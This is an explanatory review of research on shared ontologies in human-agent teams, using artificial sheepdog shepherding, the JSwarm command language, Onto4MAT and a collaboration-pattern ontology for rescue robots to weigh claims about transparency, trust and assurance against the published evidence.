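# Shared ontologies in human-agent teams: what they are claimed to deliver for transparency and assurance, and the evidence

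## Ontologies, shared models and transparency in human-agent teams

In computer science, an ontology is an explicit, formal model of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations and rules that hold among them. Hospitals use ontologies to keep disease names consistent across record systems, and roboticists use them to give robots general knowledge about objects and tasks. A human-agent team consists of people and autonomous software or robots that depend on one another to reach a common goal. Examples include a farmer with a herding drone and a rescue crew with a group of search robots.

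Some researchers propose that the people and agents on a human-agent team should share one ontology. Abbass and Hunjet (2021), in *Smart Shepherding*, want an artificial agent's inner workings to be transparent enough for a person to learn from it, use it and assure its trustworthiness, and they offer an ontology as one way to achieve this. "Ontology", "shared", "transparent" and "trustworthiness" have technical senses that differ from the everyday ones, and much of the disagreement about the proposal depends on what these words mean.

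### What an ontology contains

Philosophers first used the word "ontology" for the study of what exists. In 1993 the computer scientist Tom Gruber defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", which is now the usual short definition among AI researchers. A conceptualization is a choice about which kinds of thing to recognise in some part of the world and which relations between them matter, and specifying it means writing that choice down. Five years later Rudi Studer, Richard Benjamins and Dieter Fensel refined this to "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualisation". By "formal" they meant that a machine can read it, and by "shared" that a group accepts it, so that it records more than one engineer's private view.

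In an ontology, classes are kinds of thing, such as Sheep, Sheepdog and Flock. Individuals are particular things, such as one dog or one flock. Relations link individuals to each other, as in "this dog *herds* that flock". Axioms are general statements that constrain the rest, such as that every sheepdog is an agent, or that nothing is both a sheepdog and a sheep. A knowledge base combines an ontology with recorded facts about particular things. A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from a knowledge base and detects contradictions in it.

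### A farmer, a sheepdog and some sheep

Shepherding is a convenient example because Hussein Abbass and his collaborators at the University of New South Wales have built both robot controllers and ontologies around it. They are interested in swarms, which are difficult to direct. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) defines a swarm as a group of machines that organise themselves, so that the group's behaviour emerges from local interactions.

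In the shepherding setting, a human farmer is responsible for the mission. The farmer cannot catch sheep that run at 40 kilometres an hour, but a sheepdog can reach 50. So the farmer gives the dog a task, and the sheep move away from the dog as it approaches. If a drone or ground vehicle replaces the dog and simple robots replace the sheep, one person can steer a large group through a few intermediaries.

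Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet (2022), in *JSwarm*, describe the simplest version of the artificial dog's behaviour. The software computes the flock's centre of mass and checks whether every sheep is within a radius of it that depends on the number of sheep. If any sheep is outside, the dog picks the one furthest from the centre, goes to a collection point behind it and pushes it back towards the others. If every sheep is inside, the dog goes to a driving point behind the flock, on the line from the goal through the centre, and drives the flock to the goal. In their example, the paddock is 100 metres square, the flock stands around its middle at (50, 50), and one sheep has strayed to (20, 20), about 42 metres away. The dog heads for (15, 15), just behind the stray.

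A small knowledge base for that moment could hold four facts, with D for the dog, F for the flock and A for the stray:

- D is a sheepdog.
- F is a flock, and D herds it.
- A belongs to F.
- A is astray.

We then add an axiom that whatever belongs to a flock is a sheep, and a rule that if a sheepdog herds a flock and a sheep that belongs to that flock is astray, the sheepdog is collecting that sheep. The reasoner can now derive two statements that nobody entered. It uses the third fact and the axiom to derive that A is a sheep. Every condition of the rule then holds, so it derives that D is collecting A.

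The reasoner can also catch a conflict. If another axiom rules out collecting and driving at the same moment, and the dog's own log records that D is driving F, the knowledge base becomes inconsistent and the reasoner reports it. The reasoner does not determine which statement to give up, since the log, the claim that A is astray, or the rule could be wrong.

This small example has two weak spots. First, with two strays, the rule makes D collect both at once, whereas the actual software picks the furthest; a better ontology would need a further condition. Second, if the fact that A is astray is deleted, the reasoner does *not* derive that D is driving the flock, even if someone adds a rule that a dog drives a flock with no strays. OWL, the most common ontology language, treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false, so a person or another program has to record that the flock is complete.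 The dog's controller doesn't need that record because it checks the radius before driving the flock.

Published shepherding ontologies are much larger. The one in *Smart Shepherding* covers the actions of single dogs and of teams of dogs, the tactics that combine those actions, and five formations. A tactic such as "singling", which separates one sheep from the flock, can involve seeking the sheep while it stands, pursuing it once it runs, and then pursuing it at a distance so that the dog stays out of the target area. *Onto4MAT* (Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass, 2022) followed with a shepherding ontology for teams that mix people and artificial agents.

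### One file, several heads

Psychologists studying human crews were using a different concept, the shared mental model, long before anyone proposed giving robots an ontology. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a mental model as what allows a person to describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do. It defines a shared mental model as the degree to which teammates agree in their understanding of the equipment, the task, one another and how they work together. Hussein and colleagues list shared mental models among the factors that make human teams effective.

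Team members share a mental model when their knowledge of the task and the team is similar enough for them to predict what the others will do. If a farmer and a farmhand both expect the dog to leave the flock and fetch A, they share a model in that respect, even if neither could write the rule down.

An ontology, by contrast, is stored in a file, but two people can read it and understand it differently. Abbass and Hunjet define "patrolling" as preventing a group from leaving an area, or keeping it at a fixed distance. If the farmhand once worked as a security guard and only skims the definition, he might expect the dog to walk a circuit of the fence. The farmer, who reads the definition, expects the dog to block the gap through which the sheep are trying to leave. The same ontology also separates "fleeing" (steering away from a static target) from "evading" (steering away from a moving one),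 a distinction that ordinary English does not make.

Specialists also disagree about what a swarm is. Abbass and Hunjet define it as a kind of team whose members synchronise their actions in space or time. Hussein and colleagues, including Abbass, had earlier distinguished the two on the grounds that members of a team have distinct roles and expertise, while members of a swarm do not. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, points out that researchers also disagree on whether a swarm is one agent or many. An ontology file can settle such questions for every program that loads it, but for people its answers are only a proposal. Finding out whether people have adopted them takes training or practice, and some check on their predictions.

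An artificial teammate raises a further difficulty. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet observe that human teammates may need to align their mental models but can assume they all have similar brains. Their artificial sheepdog computes each movement as a weighted sum of "force vectors", which are attractions towards some points and repulsions from others. A human teammate might not understand these vectors, or might be overwhelmed by their number. Whether such a machine has a mental model at all is an open question. On a modest reading, "shared" means that the machine's data and rules support the same predictions that the people make.

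### Transparency and its three parts

In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021) complain that writers on explainable AI use the word "transparency" widely but define it poorly, partly because "interpretability" and "explainability" overlap and some writers use them interchangeably. They propose a hierarchy with transparency as the overarching concept and interpretability, explainability and predictability beneath it.

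The same three parts appear in *JSwarm*, with formal definitions that Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet take from an earlier paper by Abbass and others. These definitions begin with a set of languages, each of which is a set of sentences. An agent communicates translations of statements that it holds internally.

Interpretability is a function that maps a sentence in one language to a sentence in another, or in the same one. For the sheepdog, a force vector pointing at (15, 15) becomes "come to the collection point". Explainability gives the reasons the agent selected a goal, behaviour or action at a particular time. In this example, the dog is going there because A is astray. Predictability projects some of the known axioms and facts onto others, by induction (generalising from cases) or abduction (inferring what would best account for the facts). A farmer who can do this with the dog's messages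 will expect it to switch to driving once A is back with the flock.

Any one of the three can occur without the others. A dog that circles every flock clockwise is predictable even if nobody knows why. A log that faithfully translates thousands of vectors into English is interpretable, but it may contain no reasons.

The last formal definition makes transparency a function that determines how much of the other three is visible from one agent to another, and in what language. On this account, a designer sets the transparency, so the same dog could send the farmer one line whenever its behaviour changes and send an engineer every vector. The language also has to work in reverse, so that a person's sentence can be turned into force vectors. *On the Premise of a Swarm Guidance Ontology for Human-Swarm Teaming* (Baxter, Hepworth and colleagues, 2022) says that, at present, people mostly send a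 swarm only what it needs to act.

Other authorities define these terms differently. The National Academies define transparency as the understandability and predictability of a system, and define explainability separately. Part of their wording comes from Jessie Chen and colleagues, whose three-level model specifies what an agent should display. The definitions differ mostly in whether they treat one term as part of another. The common idea is that an agent's transparency is the degree to which a person can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

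### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Much of the interest in transparency comes from an interest in trust. The National Academies adopt John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. More briefly, trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent. Trustworthiness is how fit the agent actually is for a given task in given conditions, and either can change without the other.

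Suppose a farmer runs an artificial sheepdog on flat pasture for two months. Each sheep wears a collar that reports its position, and the dog brings home every stray. By the second month the farmer trusts the dog enough to stop counting heads at the gate, although the dog is no more trustworthy than on the first day, because the software and collars haven't changed. Then one collar freezes and keeps reporting a position in the middle of the flock while its sheep wanders into a gully. The dog's program finds every reported position inside the radius and drives the flock home without the missing sheep. The farmer's screen shows "driving the flock", which correctly describes what the program is doing but doesn't reveal that a sheep is missing.

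Hussein and colleagues predict much the same pattern, arguing that after constant success a person is unlikely to notice when a swarm later fails. They reason from research on other kinds of automation, where operators were less likely to detect a failure if reliability had been constant. They call the operator's state complacency, which is close to excessive trust but not quite the same. Some of the farmer's new trust was reasonable, since the system had worked for two months on flat pasture with working collars, but that is very little evidence of how it would perform with broken ones.

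For this reason, researchers usually aim for calibrated trust rather than more trust. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a review of military human-robot interaction, describes the aim as avoiding both over-trust and under-trust, and notes that writers commonly propose transparency as the means. Transparency could reduce under-trust by explaining behaviour that looks wrong. For example, an artificial dog may take a curved path to its collection point to avoid scattering the sheep. A farmer who does not know this might mistake the detour for a fault and call the dog back, and a one-line reason on the screen would prevent the mistake. Such an explanation would not have helped with the frozen collar, because the program had no record that anything was wrong.

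Assurance is justified confidence, backed by argument and evidence, that a system has a required property. In the farmer's case, the property might be that the dog leaves no sheep behind even when a collar fails. The argument would include how the system detects a failed collar, perhaps by flagging any sheep whose reported movements stop matching the flock's. The evidence would include trials in which someone deliberately freezes collars. If the trials go badly, the farmer should trust the dog less.

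People also need assurance of the information that agents send them, especially where safety depends on it. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* takes aviation as its model. Aviation regulators require real-time assurance of positioning data against standardised, quantified measures. A similar check on the collars would address the farmer's problem directly, but quantified checks can take seconds or minutes, which may be too long in a fast-moving operation.

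## The case for a shared ontology designed in advance

Even with reliable collars, the dog could know where every sheep is and still go after the wrong one. Abbass, Hunjet, Hepworth, Baxter and their colleagues want people to be able to notice such a mistake, understand it and correct it. They propose that, before the mission starts, engineers write down the concepts a team will need, so that people and machines can use them to communicate.

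Abbass and Hunjet start from the limits of equations. In Craig Reynolds's Boids, a simulation of flocking, each artificial bird stays close to its neighbours, matches their direction and avoids hitting them. These rules produce a convincing flock, but they don't describe how a bird perceives its surroundings, makes sense of them and decides what to do. Abbass and Hunjet think an artificial agent needs some organised version of these steps, which they call a cognitive architecture. They argue that this architecture should be transparent if the agent is to work in a team with a person.

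Their own architecture has five levels. The first is a statement of the mission, for example to bring all the sheep to a goal within 30 minutes, without stressing them, using five dogs of two types. The second is a goal planner, which splits the mission into sub-goals: collecting the sheep (20 minutes), driving them (7 minutes), and stopping them from leaving (3 minutes, which also serve as slack). The third level selects behaviours for each sub-goal. The fourth turns the behaviours into force vectors and chooses their weights, and the fifth drives the motors.

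A farmer could follow the top two levels without any training, but would struggle with the vectors. The trouble is at the level between them, where a dog with a sensible sub-goal might select the wrong behaviour for it. To discuss that error, the farmer and the software need a shared set of names for the behaviours, with the same meaning for each name.

### Four promised benefits

Abbass and Hunjet leave a full discussion of transparency for elsewhere and call the ontology an "important enabler" of it. They expect four benefits.

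An agent could explain its decisions in concepts that a person already knows, such as collecting a stray, but how well this works depends on the person. Abbass and Hunjet took most of their tactics from the rules of sheepdog competitions and similar sources, so a competitor will recognise "penning" and "singling" at once, but a soldier in charge of a group of drones probably won't. Few people outside robotics will know that "interposing" means heading for the predicted midpoint between other agents.

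The ontology could also help explain the same event to people with different expertise. If the dog halts some way from the flock, an engineer might want to read that it has reached its "stalling distance", the minimum separation it must keep from a sheep. The farmer might prefer "waiting, so as not to frighten them", and a vet might want to know that the dog is limiting the animals' stress. If the ontology links all three descriptions to one concept, the software can produce each of them from the same record. The advantage grows with the number of groups. Translating directly between *n* groups takes *n*(*n* − 1) one-way mappings, whereas using a common ontology takes 2*n*. Six groups would need 30 mappings without the ontology and 12 with it, but three groups would need six either way, so a small team gains little.

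A third benefit is for agents that learn. A dog that learns from scratch and chooses among eight directions every second has about 10⁵⁴ possible courses of action in one minute. If it instead picks one of the ontology's 25 individual actions every ten seconds, it has about 244 million. It should therefore learn faster, and what it learns is a sequence of named actions that another agent can interpret. However, it can't discover a useful manoeuvre that nobody has named. *Towards Ontology-Guided Learning for Shepherding* (Campbell, 2021) reviewed earlier learning strategies with this use of an ontology in mind.

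Finally, a person could use the ontology to diagnose an agent's undesirable behaviour, or to assure its performance and suitability for an operating environment. Unlike diagnosis, which starts from something that has already gone wrong, assurance has to cover things that haven't happened yet.

### The premises

Abbass and Hunjet present these benefits as a list. The wider case that they and their colleagues make depends on several premises, some of which need much more evidence than others:

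1. *People and agents on a team have to inform each other in both directions.* Hussein and colleagues argue that a human-swarm team cannot collaborate effectively otherwise. They identify five groups of indicators for the interface: mission performance, interaction, mission complexity, swarm automation and the state of the human. It is hard to see how a team could manage without some such exchange.
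2. *The agent's own representation is unsuitable for this exchange.* This is plausible for a stream of force vectors. It might be false for an agent whose program already works through a short list of named steps.
3. *Designers can find concepts that are both familiar to the people and accurate about the program.* This needs evidence on both counts. A concept can be familiar and misleading, or accurate and obscure.
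4. *Designers can settle those concepts before the work starts.* There are good reasons to try: people need time to learn the terms, machines from different makers have to load the same file, and testers need something fixed to test. Whether the concepts survive a mission full of surprises is an empirical question.
5. *People who receive messages in these concepts understand the agent better than people who receive other messages.* Only experiments with participants and a comparison group can establish this.
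6. *People who understand the agent better will learn more from it, use it better and judge its trustworthiness more accurately.* This also needs evidence. A farmer who understood the dog's program perfectly could still have missed the frozen collar.

The search for familiar concepts is particularly hard for swarms. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm*, which draws on experts' perspectives, notes that it is still unclear what explanations people should expect from a swarm and which questions those explanations should answer. A swarm's collective behaviour may also be more than the sum of what its robots do individually, so an accurate account of each robot might not explain why the swarm split in two.

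Abbass and Hunjet support their case with argument and illustrations. Their chapter has no experiment or participants, so it does not test the claims about human understanding. It does include an ontology, so readers can examine how well its concepts fit together.

### The layers of the shepherding ontology

The ontology begins with what one dog can do and builds up to what a coordinated group can do.

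| Layer | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual actions | 25 | Pursuing: steering towards the predicted position of a moving target |
| Individual tactics | 7 | Penning: driving the flock into a small enclosure and closing the door |
| Team actions | 7 | Splitting: dividing the team into two or more clusters |
| Team tactics | 9 | Sweep covering: moving the team across an area to detect as many sheep as possible |
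| Formations | 5 | Vee: arranging the team like the letter V |
| Synchronisation | 2 categories | Synchronous: all members act at once, for example when the farmer whistles |

A tactic is a series of organised behaviours that achieves an intent. The distinction between actions and tactics lets designers change one without the other. For example, a dog could learn a better way of pursuing and use it in the same tactics. Abbass and Hunjet also think that a person who doesn't know these concepts and their effects cannot know what to expect when the dog responds to a command. The same labels help software recognise what a dog or a flock is doing from its movements.

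Synchronisation matters because, by their definition, it turns a team into a swarm. It can also be asynchronous, as when people line up and each waits for the person on the right to stand still. An observer who knows that three dogs are using an asynchronous strategy will expect them to start one after another, while an observer who doesn't might suspect a delay in the radio link.

Abbass and Hunjet took most of the individual actions from Reynolds and most of the team actions from a paper on multi-robot flocking. They tried to standardise the terms where papers used different names for the same concept, and they supplied a definition where a paper used a concept without defining it.

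They published the result as a diagram and tables of English definitions. A reasoner cannot use English sentences, so someone would first have to turn the definitions into axioms, which would expose some problems. For example, "offset pursuing" is defined as steering "near but directly into" a moving target, but the next sentence says that the pursuer keeps its distance. A human reader will guess that the first sentence is missing a "not", but if an engineer encoded it literally, the dog would run into the sheep.

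"Herding" is harder to repair. Abbass and Hunjet list it as a team tactic, which they say requires at least two individuals. Yet in *JSwarm*, Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet have a single dog announce that it is herding the flock. If an engineer encoded the requirement in OWL as "every act of herding has at least two performers" and then recorded that dog D is herding flock F, the reasoner would infer a second, unrecorded performer instead of reporting an error, because OWL treats missing facts as unknown. That inference could mislead the farmer if D is working alone.

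Problems like these partly support the case for formal ontologies. Two researchers could use "herding" in slightly different ways for years without noticing, and writing an axiom for the term gives them a chance to discover the difference before a mission. The problems also show how much work remains after someone has drawn up a list of definitions.

### Locating a fault in singling

In singling, after *seeking* the standing sheep and *pursuing* it once it runs, the dog should switch to *offset pursuing* to stay out of the target area. Suppose that it enters the area anyway. From the fence, all the farmer can see is a dog in the wrong place. If the software records the current tactic and action every tenth of a second, the farmer or an engineer can use the ontology's terms to narrow down the fault:

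- If the record shows "penning" as the tactic, the dog was carrying out the wrong job, and the fault is in how it selected the tactic or in the command it received.
- If it shows "singling" and "offset pursuing" as the dog crossed the boundary, the dog changed behaviour in time but failed to keep its distance. The weights, the motors or the stored position of the boundary could be at fault.
- If it shows "singling" and "pursuing", the dog was still running straight after the sheep when it should have been hanging back. The fault is in the switch between the two behaviours.

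Suppose the record shows the last of these. The engineer checks the code for the switch and finds that the dog changes to offset pursuing only once the sheep is inside the target area. If the dog is running at 10 metres per second, 3 metres behind the sheep, it crosses the boundary 0.3 seconds after the sheep and has no room to stop. The engineer changes the condition so that the dog switches when the sheep is still 15 metres away, then runs the test again.

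This is the most convincing case for the fourth benefit. The farmer can tell the engineer where to look without understanding the vectors, and the engineer doesn't need to have watched the dog. This works only if the recorded label matches what the controller was doing at the time. If the dog logged "pursuing" while computing something else, the engineer would look in the wrong piece of code.

It is less clear how much the ontology itself contributes. The labels alone provide most of the benefit, and an ordinary program could store them. The ontology adds definitions that distinguish the two kinds of pursuing, and it can record that singling should end with the more distant kind. A reasoner could then use that rule to flag the faulty run before anyone looked at it. Somebody would have to add the rule, though, because Abbass and Hunjet give the sequence only as an example of what singling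 "may require".

### A command language with three verbs

A shared set of concepts is of little use unless people and agents can make sentences with it. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet designed the language JSwarm for this purpose, inspired by Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of Australia's Northern Territory. Jingulu has only three main verbs, roughly "come", "go" and "do", and combines them with roots that carry more specific meanings. A speaker says something like "see-do" for looking at someone and "eat-go" for an animal that goes to its food.

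JSwarm suits a machine that moves by attraction and repulsion. Its verb "come" stands for attraction, "go" for repulsion and "do" for staying put. A second, supporting verb gives the purpose, such as collecting or driving. One sentence can convey that Dog 1 should come to the point (40, 40) within 30 seconds and spend 20 seconds collecting Sheep 5. Other sentence types express an agent's intentions and state. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet think the scheme extends well beyond herding sheep. When a robot drops off a parcel, for example, the destination attracts the parcel and the robot repels it.

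An ontology could supply the meanings of the supporting verbs. The grammar would stay the same across domains, and engineers would replace only the ontology. A team that cleans the ocean with underwater robots could keep the three verbs and replace "herding" with its own terms.

JSwarm is meant to connect three representations inside the agent: one for controlling movement, one for reasoning about goals and one for communicating. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet set four requirements for them:

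- Each representation must be able to express whatever the mission requires.
- Each must be fast enough to keep up with the others. If the controller acts every second, the planner produces a plan every 5 seconds and the dog has to explain itself every 20 seconds, a sentence that takes 25 seconds to produce arrives too late. The dog would have to leave some of its actions unexplained.
- A statement at one level must have an equivalent at the others, with no meaning added or lost.
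- Sentences should map onto each other as directly as possible, which helps with both speed and meaning.

They conclude, ambitiously, that the equivalence requirement would let testers assure one level and then assure the others with little extra work. Suppose testers have established that the dog will never make or accept an unethical request. If everything the controller executes is equivalent to some request, and the mappings between the levels are correct and complete, then the controller won't produce unethical behaviour either.

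The inference is valid for what the dog is trying to do, but it does not cover everything that happens in the paddock. A dog might accept an ethical request to drive the flock along a riverbank, then skid on wet grass and send two sheep into the water. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet mention that noise, terrain and weather can make the actual state differ from the planned one. The condition about the mappings is also hard to meet. They say their paper provides direct mappings between JSwarm and the force vectors, but they leave connecting the language to the control and reasoning representations for future work.

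The messages that the artificial sheepdog would send in the paddock with the stray A demonstrate the language. The dog announces that it intends to herd the flock, that it is collecting A, and that it is going to the collection point to do so. It then pushes A towards the centre of the flock. The dog drifts out of position, goes to a new collection point at (30, 30) and tries again. Once A has joined the others, the dog announces that it is driving the flock, goes to a driving point at (75, 75) and drives the flock towards (100, 100).

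The example seems to have a mistake at the end. If the flock is still near the middle of the paddock, a dog at (75, 75) stands between it and the corner at (100, 100), and the sheep would run away from the goal. Either the flock drifted a long way while the dog was collecting A, or one pair of coordinates is wrong. A reader can find this problem by sketching the positions given in a dozen readable messages, but it would be much harder to find in a list of force vectors. To that extent, the example supports the case for a shared ontology better than a flawless one would have.

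The messages do not appear to have come from a working robot, since the acknowledgements thank a colleague, Adam Aly, for role-playing the AI to formulate an example. The paper therefore supports JSwarm with an argument and a worked illustration. Its authors plan studies with human participants and want to use a complex scenario, because people who find a task trivial may see no need for explanations. This is sensible, but it also means that the simple paddock scenario provides little evidence about whether the language helps anyone.

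Part of their motivation is out of date. They reject unrestricted natural language as too ambiguous for human-AI interaction "given the current state of technological advances". They published this in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and language models now handle loosely worded instructions far better than the systems they had in mind. The two sides still need to mean the same thing, but a restricted grammar is no longer the obvious way to achieve that.

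### From sheepdogs to teams in general

Hepworth and colleagues try to make the approach general in Onto4MAT, the "Ontology for Generalised Multi-Agent Teaming". They observe that AI systems that support teams have mostly relied on rules triggered by the mode of interaction. Such a rule might shorten every message when an operator switches from a screen to a voice link. This helps to deliver the message, but it doesn't ensure that the operator and the agent understand it the same way. Hepworth and colleagues argue that both need formal representations of the concepts in their shared world to reach that common understanding.

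Onto4MAT has a general model of human-agent teaming and applies it to a shepherding scenario. Abbass and Hunjet had mostly started from sheepdog tactics and worked towards teams. A general model is attractive because much of what people need to know about a teammate isn't specific to shepherding. A rescue crew, like a farmer, wants to know each robot's role, goals and constraints. If both can use the same upper concepts, designers only have to rewrite the specialised ones. The paper's abstract presents the scenario as an illustration and reports no test with people.

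Baxter and colleagues propose a more abstract model, a meta-ontology, whose concepts more specific ontologies can build on. They want the exchange between a person and a swarm to cover the whole logic of teaming, including what each side is thinking, and they want the interpretation of messages to continue throughout the mission. They argue that an ontology makes two-way interpretation possible, which brings transparency, and that transparency helps the parties form a shared understanding and awareness of the situation, which makes the team effective through trust.

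Every step in this chain could fail. People may ignore a correct interpretation because they are busy, or they may understand the swarm well and conclude that they shouldn't trust it. That would be a good outcome if the swarm is unreliable, although it would not look like effective teaming. Baxter and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual, and the abstract of their five-page paper mentions no experiment. They call an ontology *one* formal construct that allows two-way interpretation, which leaves room for others.

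Later work by the same group partly changed who benefits from the ontology. *Context Awareness in Swarm Systems* (Hepworth, 2023) uses an ontology-guided architecture to help artificial sheepdogs recognise different kinds of swarm and respond to them. This could make the sheepdogs more capable teammates, but not necessarily easier for the people working with them to understand.

### Onto4MAT in 2026

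Hepworth and Abbass, who co-authored Onto4MAT, discuss it again with Zena Assaad and Austin Wyatt in *Meaningful Human Command*. They present it as an example of a shared mental model and write that it lets information flow in both directions. They also suggest a new use for it in "mission command", a common practice in Western armies in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the method to subordinates. To give such orders to a robot, someone has to encode the commander's intent in a form that the machine can act on, and the four authors think Onto4MAT "could drive this encoding". They describe Onto4MAT as specifying how to represent decisions, roles, effects, constraints and justifications.

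In a fictional story used to illustrate mission command, an autonomous ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle, in ordinary speech, to put concealment before speed. The vehicle should notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but it is in a radio dead zone and the message fails. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards.

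The story contains a better argument for an ontology than the one it is used to make. The commander's order requires the vehicle to *notify* someone at 5%. Later in the story, 5% is an "allowable limit" and the detour was "originally unapproved", as if the vehicle had needed *permission*. Human soldiers might disagree about which the commander meant, and a wounded soldier's life could depend on the answer. If an ontology had separate concepts for a duty to report and a duty to wait for approval, someone would have to choose between them before the vehicle left. Designers would also have to foresee the need for a rule about what happens when the radio fails.

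The story adds no evidence for Onto4MAT, because the vehicle is imaginary, no software in the story runs the ontology, and the chapter reports no new test of it. The sentence about enabling two-way information flow cites the 2022 paper. A reader in 2026 could easily take that sentence for a finding, but the 2022 abstract offers "building blocks" for communication and shared understanding.

Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and Abbass say that research on human-robot interaction measures shared understanding only on the human side, largely with questionnaires and scales, and that nobody has measured, formalised or even defined the machine's understanding. Researchers could make progress by adopting the modest sense of "shared" and testing only whether predictions agree. They could stop a mission at several points, record what the farmer and the reasoner each predict the dog will do next, and count how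 often the predictions match each other and what the dog does.

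## The case for a shared model that the team builds while it works

The shepherding ontology contains the tactics its designers thought of. Suppose that in the third week a farmer finds that if he stands in a broken gateway, the artificial dog can bring the flock along the fence without losing any sheep. The farmer now relies on this unplanned arrangement, but the dog has no record of it and may take another route tomorrow.

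Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns*, argue that teams learn much of their good teamwork as a person and an adaptive agent keep adjusting to each other and new ways of working emerge. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, call the successful ones collaboration patterns. They want the shared model to let the team record and revise these patterns during the work.

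### Plays and patterns

Designers of human-agent teams usually write the joint behaviours themselves. Military researchers, for example, use "plays", which are instructions for how each team member should act in a particular situation. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), also at TNO, offer a library of common team behaviours that developers can plug into an existing autonomous system. One such behaviour is sending a commander information before anyone asks for it.

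A team can rehearse a play, and testers can test it, only after someone has thought of it. Van Zoelen and colleagues also argue that existing ontologies of plays do not describe a play's internal structure, so they give an agent little help in changing one step while keeping the rest.

Their argument depends on useful patterns emerging. An earlier paper, *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021), reports an experiment in which people worked with a virtual robot to free earthquake victims from rubble in a simple simulation. The robot used reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour those that earned rewards. Only the robot could lift large rocks, but the person was better at foreseeing that a rock would fall on the victim. The pairs settled into stable ways of working and then switched abruptly to others. What the robot learned also differed slightly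 depending on whether the person adapted to it.

*Human-Machine Co-Learning*, Van Zoelen's 2025 doctoral thesis, reports that people and robots often strayed from these patterns and that some teams never performed well. In a handover task with a physical robot arm and six participants, three of the pairs met all five of the researchers' criteria for learning together. Van Zoelen suspects that teams strayed partly because they had no way to communicate about the patterns, which a shared record would give them. Adaptation itself may not need such a record, since one of the propositions accompanying the thesis is that an AI system can adapt properly to a human partner without a formal model of that person.

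### Fixed concepts and changeable patterns

Van Zoelen and colleagues set five requirements for their ontology:

1. It stores collaboration patterns and specifies their structure.
2. It models the context at a level that people can understand.
3. It helps the agent to reason about whether a pattern suits a particular context.
4. It accepts updates while the team is working.
5. It separates the general concepts from the particular entries that the team uses in a task.

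The last requirement limits the fourth by keeping the general concepts and relations, called the *upper ontology*, fixed. If either partner could redefine "actor" or "task" halfway through a rescue, the other could no longer interpret the older patterns. The team can still add to or change the *lower ontology*, which contains instances of these concepts and relations, including the patterns themselves.

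People do this in a drag-and-drop interface with coloured blocks for things such as the actors, objects, locations and actions in the rescue task. They drag some blocks into an area called "Situation" to specify when a pattern applies, and others into an area called "What we do" to specify the actions. The researchers chose blocks over free text so that people could express only what the ontology can represent.

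In their main example, the human clears some small rocks from a pile and then waits for the robot to clear the large ones. In outline, the entry looks like this:

- **Situation:** a pile contains both small and large rocks.
- **What we do:** the human clears away small rocks; the human waits; the robot clears away large rocks.

When the robot next encounters a mixed pile, it can match the situation to this entry and expect the human to start. If the team then discovers that clearing the small rocks first makes a large one roll towards the victim, the human can change the order of the blocks without an engineer having to rewrite the robot's program.

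Even this example doesn't quite fit the ontology. The human waits *while* the robot works, but the blocks form a sequence. The entry also doesn't specify when the human should stop waiting.

Designers still have to choose the blocks in advance. If the farmer learns that rattling a feed bucket brings the flock faster, he can't record it unless somebody has made a block for rattling or for buckets. The disagreement with Abbass and Hunjet is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both groups want designers to settle a vocabulary before the mission, but Abbass and Hunjet also list the tactics, while van Zoelen and colleagues let the team work out its own combinations of blocks.

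### Ten students and 14 video clips

Van Zoelen and colleagues recruited ten students near the end of AI-related master's programmes to test whether people could write patterns in the ontology's terms. Each student joined a video call, practised the rescue task and watched 14 short clips from the 2021 experiment. The researchers had already identified a pattern in every clip. The students used the blocks to describe the patterns they saw and explained their thinking aloud. The researchers compared each description with their own and coded it as correct, semi-correct or incorrect.

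Overall, the students' descriptions made sense and at least partly matched the researchers'. The paper gives no overall rate of correct descriptions, so it is hard to tell how closely they matched. One student ignored the interface's syntax and wrote almost nothing. All ten had trouble with one clip, in which events depended on intentions that the human's behaviour barely revealed.

The students left out the human's waiting, although they often recorded the robot's. In the rock example, this omission would remove the middle step, so the robot would have no reason to expect the human to stand back. Most students also described the human and the robot separately in at least some clips, which left out the coordination the pattern was supposed to capture.

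Many students noticed that the human was directing the robot, but they struggled to express it. Some described the human as standing still or moving back and forth. Some wrote that the robot moved to the human, and others put the human's actions in the "Situation" area, as if the person were part of the setting. Students also wanted to show that one action triggered another, but they had no suitable block for this. Van Zoelen and colleagues propose adding parallel actions, along with conditions that must hold before and after an action.

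These results show that people with a good deal of AI training can write descriptions in the ontology's terms, though with significant gaps. A firefighter might find it harder, or might notice the waiting that the students missed. The students were watching other people's teamwork, and no robot had to act on what they wrote, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could use the descriptions or whether a team would work better with them.

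### The Collaboration Book in live rescues

Van Zoelen addressed both questions in the last experiment of the thesis, which compared human-agent teams that had the ontology and interface, together named the Collaboration Book, with teams that did not. This time people worked with an adaptive agent. They could record patterns they noticed, and the agent could then carry out each pattern whenever it applied.

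Teams with the Collaboration Book improved more over time than teams without it, and participants rated the collaboration much more positively. The performance advantage did not last when the task became more complex, which is when a team would most want a revisable model to help.

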